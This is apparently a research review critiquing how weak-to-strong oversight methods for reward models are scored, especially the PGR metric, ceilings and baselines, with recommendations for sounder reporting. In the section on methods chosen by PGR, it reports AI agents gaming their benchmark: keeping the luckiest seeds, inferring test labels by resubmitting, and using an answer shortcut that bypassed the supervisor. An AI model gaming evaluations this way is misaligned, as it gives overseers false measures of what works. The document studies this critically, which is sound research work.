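Students got 42.2% of these disputed questions right. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge from the supervisor, since the gold-trained model had got them wrong. But a second gold-trained run would also get some of them right, because two runs rarely make exactly the same mistakes. The fair comparison is between the students and that second run. The students still scored 3.8 points below the gold-trained models on average, so what they learned from their supervisors was not enough to pass the ceiling.

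Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, argue from theory that a weakly supervised model can beat a large model trained on expert demonstrations. They study agents that complete a task through a series of actions. A small agent attempts each task many times, and a large agent learns from the points where successful and failed attempts diverge. In experiments, the large agent sometimes outperformed one trained on expert demonstrations.

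The argument assumes that the large model can follow a better policy than the one it learns from the experts, and that this policy ranks every successful attempt above the failed one it is paired with. The first assumption alone means that the expert-trained model isn't a maximum. The task environment also scores each attempt, so the student learns from reliable reports of success and failure, while the ceiling model is trained only on examples of success. In reward modeling, the student has no similar information, because its supervisor's mistakes go uncorrected.

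### What the ceiling still measures

There is also theory on the ceiling's side. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, analyse label refinement, in which the large model sees the weak labels and writes improved ones. They assume that a language model answers by working out which of several hidden "concepts" a question calls for, and that the target task changes how often each concept applies. If *q*(*k*′) is how often the target calls for concept *k*′, the refined labels use concept *k* with frequency

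$$\hat q(k) = \sum_{k'} q(k')\,P(k \mid k')$$

where *P*(*k* | *k*′) is the chance that the model infers *k* when the right concept is *k*′. Suppose the target calls for concept A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the model confuses them one time in ten. The refined labels then follow A only 74% of the time. More data won't correct this, whereas gold labels from the target would show the right mixture.

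Somerstep and colleagues prove that ordinary training on weak labels also leaves a permanent error. In their test on school maths problems, refinement did worse than training on gold data, which came from a more capable language model. They describe an idealised procedure that removes the error, so the limit applies to current methods and not to weak labels in general. The result supports treating the strong ceiling as an upper bound only when the ceiling model is trained on gold labels from the target data, because gold labels from the source data also have the wrong mixture of concepts.

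A source-trained ceiling is still useful as a control. It has the same size, source data and training recipe as the student and differs mainly in its labels, so comparing the two shows how using weak labels instead of gold ones affects performance. If the student scores higher on a target, the ceiling is not an upper bound there, but the comparison still shows that the weak labels helped.

A target-trained ceiling also helps a developer decide whether to collect gold labels for the new kind of data. In Le and colleagues' experiments, moving from source gold labels to target gold labels added 5.2 points on average, while replacing weak source labels with gold ones added between 0.2 and 2.8. A developer who can afford only one set of gold labels would usually do better to label target data, unless the target were PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL were available.

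For both comparisons, the ceiling needs the same number of training examples as the student, several runs, and any extra help the student receives. For example, some of ANCHOR's 11 wins over the source-trained ceiling may come from its anchoring term, which the gold-trained models lacked.

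## How should an oversight method be scored when the ceiling is unreliable?

When the test data shift, researchers should judge an oversight method mainly by its raw accuracy on several target datasets, alongside the accuracy of its supervisor and some simple baselines. PGR, the usual score, divides the student's gain over the weak supervisor by the gap between the ceiling and that supervisor. It means little when the gap is small, and it ranks methods in reverse order when the gap is negative. In eight of Le and colleagues' 24 transfers, the source-trained ceiling beats the supervisor by less than two points, ties with it or does worse.

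### When the ceiling is below the supervisor

The clearest failure is the Qwen transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, where the supervisor scored 59.43% and the source-trained ceiling 58.40%. The SEAM student did far better than both, at 67.63%. Its PGR is

$$\frac{67.63 - 59.43}{58.40 - 59.43} = \frac{8.20}{-1.03} \approx -796\%$$

ANCHOR's student scored 56.82%, which is worse than both the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling. Because the ceiling is also below the weak supervisor, PGR divides one negative number by another, and the student's loss of 2.61 points becomes a PGR of +253%. The confidence term gets +153% and ordinary weak-label training gets +4%, so PGR ranks all four methods in the reverse order of their accuracy. Each extra point of accuracy lowers a student's PGR by 97 percentage points.

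The target-trained ceiling scored 71.31%, which makes the gap 11.88 points. SEAM's PGR is then 69% and ANCHOR's is −22%, which ranks the two methods correctly. However, this version of PGR penalises a method even for accuracy that training on gold labels from the source would also have lost.

PGR also fails when the supervisor and the ceiling tie. For Qwen models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on RAIL, the supervisor and the source-trained ceiling both scored 81.50%, so calculating PGR would require dividing by zero. The four students scored between 78.83% and 83.35%, but PGR can't rank them.

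Le and colleagues publish PGR only for tests on source data, but even there the gap between supervisor and ceiling can nearly vanish. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen's supervisor scored 87.97% and its ceiling 88.05%, a difference of one pair in a test set of 1,222. ANCHOR's student gained 2.21 points over the supervisor, or 27 pairs, which gives a PGR of more than 2,700%. PGR would have halved if the ceiling had got one more pair right, and would have been about −2,700% if it had got two fewer right.

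### How small gaps magnify noise

Suppose the measured accuracies of the student, the supervisor and the ceiling have independent errors, each with standard error σ. If *G* is the gap between ceiling and supervisor, then roughly

$$SE(\text{PGR}) \approx \frac{\sigma}{|G|}\sqrt{1 + \text{PGR}^2 + (1-\text{PGR})^2}$$

If σ is one point and the PGR is 50%, the standard error of the PGR is 6 percentage points when the gap is 20 points and 61 percentage points when the gap is 2 points.

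The approximation is unreliable when the gap is within about two standard errors of zero. A gap of zero is then consistent with the data, so no finite range of PGR values is safe to report. By this standard, PGR is usable in only 12 of the 24 transfers in Le and colleagues' study, those where the larger model's lead was significant.

Averaging PGR over many datasets doesn't solve the problem, because the datasets with the smallest gaps dominate the average. ANCHOR's PGR averages about 400% over the 12 tests on source data, but dividing its total gain by the total gap gives 105%, which is much closer to what happened. SEAM's average is more misleading. It is close to zero over the six Qwen tests on source data, which suggests that SEAM matched its supervisor, but SEAM was 6.5 points less accurate on average. PKU-SafeRLHF, where the gap was only one pair, contributed about +4,200% and cancelled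 out heavy losses on the other five tests.

PGR can also mislead when the gap is positive. Jeon and colleagues used the same half-billion-parameter supervisor to train two students on medical exam questions. With RAVEN, the 7B student reached 26.5% accuracy, 0.8 points above the supervisor, and the 70B student reached 27.7%, 2.0 points above it. The 7B student had the higher PGR, 42.6% against 19.0%, because its ceiling was only 1.9 points above the supervisor. The 70B student's lower PGR correctly reflects that it had more left to gain, but a developer who wants accurate answers would still choose the 70B student.

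Reporting PGR gains in relative terms exaggerates them further. On text classification under distribution shift, Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN improved on the best alternative by 57% in PGR but by 1.4% in accuracy.

### What the other measures hide

Several alternatives avoid dividing by the gap between the ceiling and the supervisor:

- Weak-to-strong raw gain is the student's accuracy on source data minus the supervisor's.
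- Absolute out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on the target.
- Net transfer score is the gain on the target minus any accuracy the student lost, relative to its supervisor, on the source.
- The target-ceiling gap is the target-trained ceiling's accuracy minus the student's.
- Elicitation, from GENIES, is the student's target accuracy divided by the model's target-tuned capability.
- Headroom closed is the student's gain divided by the distance from the starting score to 100%.

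The table shows them applied to the Qwen transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful. Gains and gaps are in percentage points, and the target-trained ceiling is a proxy for target-tuned capability.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Confidence term | SEAM | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the target | 59.39% | 57.85% | 67.63% | 56.82% |
| PGR, source-trained ceiling | +4% | +153% | −796% | +253% |
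| PGR, target-trained ceiling | −0.3% | −13% | +69% | −22% |
| Raw gain on the source | −3.06 | −2.30 | −11.59 | +0.33 |
| Gain on the target | −0.04 | −1.58 | +8.20 | −2.61 |
| Net transfer score | −3.10 | −3.88 | −3.39 | −2.61 |
| Target-ceiling gap | 11.92 | 13.46 | 3.68 | 14.49 |
| Elicitation | 83% | 81% | 95% | 80% |
| Headroom closed | −0.1% | −4% | +20% | −6% |

The raw gain on the source favours ANCHOR, the least accurate method on the target. This gain doesn't measure performance on new data, so it can't replace a transfer test.

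The gain on the target ranks the methods correctly and is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how large a gain was possible. SEAM's 8.20-point gain is impressive when the target-trained ceiling is 11.88 points above the supervisor, but would be less so if the ceiling were 30 points above. Comparing gains across supervisors is also unfair because, as *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) points out, a skill that starts lower gains more points for the same effort.

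ANCHOR also ranks first on net transfer score, but SEAM falls to third because it lost 11.59 points on HelpSteer3. Le and colleagues designed the score to penalise methods that gain on new data by getting worse on familiar data. That makes sense for a reward model that has to handle both. But under this score, a point lost on the source cancels a point gained on the target, which won't suit a developer who only needs the target.

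The net transfer score also overlaps with the gain on the target. Le and colleagues count ANCHOR as best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons, which cover 12 raw gains on the source, 24 gains on the target and 24 net transfer scores. ANCHOR never fell below its supervisor on source data, so its net transfer score always equals its gain on the target, and whenever it wins on the gain it also wins on the score. If each transfer is counted once, by accuracy on the target, ANCHOR comes first in 11 of 24, still more than any other method.

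The target-ceiling gap can't be distorted by a small denominator, but it leaves out the supervisor's performance. ANCHOR's gap of 14.49 points, for example, doesn't show that the student did worse than the small model that taught it. Any fault in the target-trained ceiling also affects the gap. A Qwen student with a gap of zero on PKU-SafeRLHF would still be seven points behind the model trained on gold labels from RAIL.

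Elicitation makes every method look respectable, because it doesn't start from guessing. A coin toss would get 70% on this transfer, so ANCHOR's 80% is less than it seems. Clymer and colleagues therefore also define differential elicitation, which subtracts the accuracy *Z* that the model has before any preference training:

$$\text{DE} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

Here *S* is target accuracy after training on the source and *T* is target-tuned capability. The subtraction makes a big difference. The 30B model has 87% elicitation from Python to US history, but its differential elicitation averages only 7% across all the extreme shifts. Most of the apparent transfer was already available before training, by simply picking the more predictable response. On the 15 hardest shifts, ordinary LoRA fine-tuning averages 4% out of a possible 48% or so.

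Le and colleagues don't report how the Qwen 8B chat model scores without training, so SEAM's differential elicitation is unknown. It would be 18% if the untrained model scored 55% on Anthropic Helpful, but 4% if the model scored 65%. In the second case, SEAM would mostly have preserved judgement that the model already had.

Headroom closed is a stable measure because a perfect score is fixed, but a perfect score may be unattainable. On Anthropic Helpful, where the human labels are noisy, even the ceiling model trained on target data closes only 29% of the distance to it.

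### Do methods chosen by PGR hold up?

PGR matters more once people, or AI systems, use it to choose which methods to pursue. In the main example from 2026, an Anthropic experiment, Wen and colleagues set nine AI agents to raise PGR on chat preferences. The ceiling model was trained on source data, while the test data came partly from elsewhere. The team deliberately picked two models with a substantial gap in ability, which keeps PGR's denominator from being tiny.

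The bigger problem was that the agents could submit predictions and receive a PGR as often as they liked. They tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. They also worked out test labels by changing one answer, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. Capping submissions stopped this only at very low limits, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had essentially become a validation set.

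Repeated testing inflates the winner's score even without cheating. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each accuracy has an independent error of one point. The top scorer will look about 2.6 points better than it is. If the gap between ceiling and supervisor is 10 points, that adds 26 percentage points to its PGR.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team then tested two of the leading methods on maths and coding, where they could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 94% on maths and 47% on coding, which was still double the best human-tuned result. The second reached 75% on maths but made performance worse on coding. It relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker for code. These tests retrained the student on each new task, so they show that a method can work on new tasks, but not that a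 reward model trained on one dataset judges another well.

The trial on Claude Sonnet 4, which found no significant gain, is harder to interpret. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached a PGR of 78% on the chat data, not the top method, which reached 97%. They suspect they didn't draw out the model's own preferences well enough for the method to use them.

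It is also unclear how much of the recovered gap came from learning better from weak labels. One of the top methods, with a PGR of 93%, combined 16 trained models and judged every pair in both orders. If the ceiling was a single model that saw each pair in one order, some of that 93% came from averaging, which would have raised the ceiling too.

Out-of-distribution tests didn't catch every shortcut. On maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it had the student ignore the supervisor and choose that answer. High-scoring tricks like this also worked on the team's harder test problems. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

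Of the methods EleutherAI had retested earlier, only the confidence term showed possible signs of improving results consistently. In Le and colleagues' later experiments, the confidence term beat ordinary training by only 0.1 points on new data and was 0.6 points worse on the source data.

The August 2026 follow-up *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* dropped the trained ceiling. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in small open models. They scored each method by how much headroom it closed on three to five benchmarks and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on even one benchmark scored zero overall. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods they tested on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger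 worked there too.

When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. That is probably the most useful lesson for reward modelling, though the study had no weak supervisor, and beating an untrained model is easier than matching one trained on gold labels.

### A sounder way to report results

A study should first publish the raw accuracy of every model on every test set. Readers can then calculate any of the measures above and spot mistakes. For example, Le and colleagues list ANCHOR's gain as 1.85 points for Qwen's transfer from PKU-SafeRLHF to RAIL, but the gain calculated from their published accuracy table is 0.93.

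The ceiling needs as much tuning as the method. If the supervisor scores 60% and the student 66%, a poorly tuned ceiling at 67% gives a PGR of 86%, while a well-tuned one at 72% gives 50%. Le and colleagues tried three anchor strengths for ANCHOR on HelpSteer3 validation data, but they describe no similar search for the ceiling.

A study should not rely on a single ceiling. Several runs with different seeds would show how much of the gap comes from randomness in training, and the study should report both a source-trained and a target-trained ceiling. Gold-trained models from other datasets can reveal a ceiling that is too low. In the PKU-SafeRLHF case where the gap is one pair, using the RAIL-trained Qwen 8B model as the reference cuts ANCHOR's PGR from more than 2,700% to 30%. Researchers should choose such a reference on validation data, because picking the highest of several test scores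 would overstate what is attainable. They should omit PGR where the gap might be zero.

Two simple baselines would help explain a good or bad score. One is a zero-shot judge, meaning the large model asked to choose the better response without preference training. Wen and colleagues included one with a carefully optimised prompt. If the judge does as well as the student, the weak labels added nothing. The other is a rule that picks the longer response, or the shorter one where the source data favour short answers. On Anthropic Helpful, this length rule roughly matches or beats Qwen's supervisor and ceiling, and three of the four students. Only SEAM's student clearly outperformed it.

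Researchers should test methods on several target datasets because the best method changes from one to another. Someone who tested Qwen only on Anthropic Helpful would choose SEAM. But SEAM was the least accurate of the four methods over all 24 transfers, and when the source was RAIL and the target was Anthropic Harmless, its student scored 10.8 points below its supervisor. Researchers should also hold out at least one dataset until they have chosen a method.

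Each comparison needs a confidence interval that accounts for the models having judged the same pairs. For example, if SEAM's student and its supervisor disagreed on 700 of the 2,332 Anthropic Helpful pairs, the 95% interval for the 8.2-point gain would run from about 6 to 10 points. For a ratio such as PGR, researchers can draw test pairs at random with replacement, recalculate all three accuracies from that draw, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling changes sign in more than a few draws, PGR isn't worth reporting. Resampling captures only the uncertainty from the choice of test pairs, so researchers should repeat it with models from different training runs.
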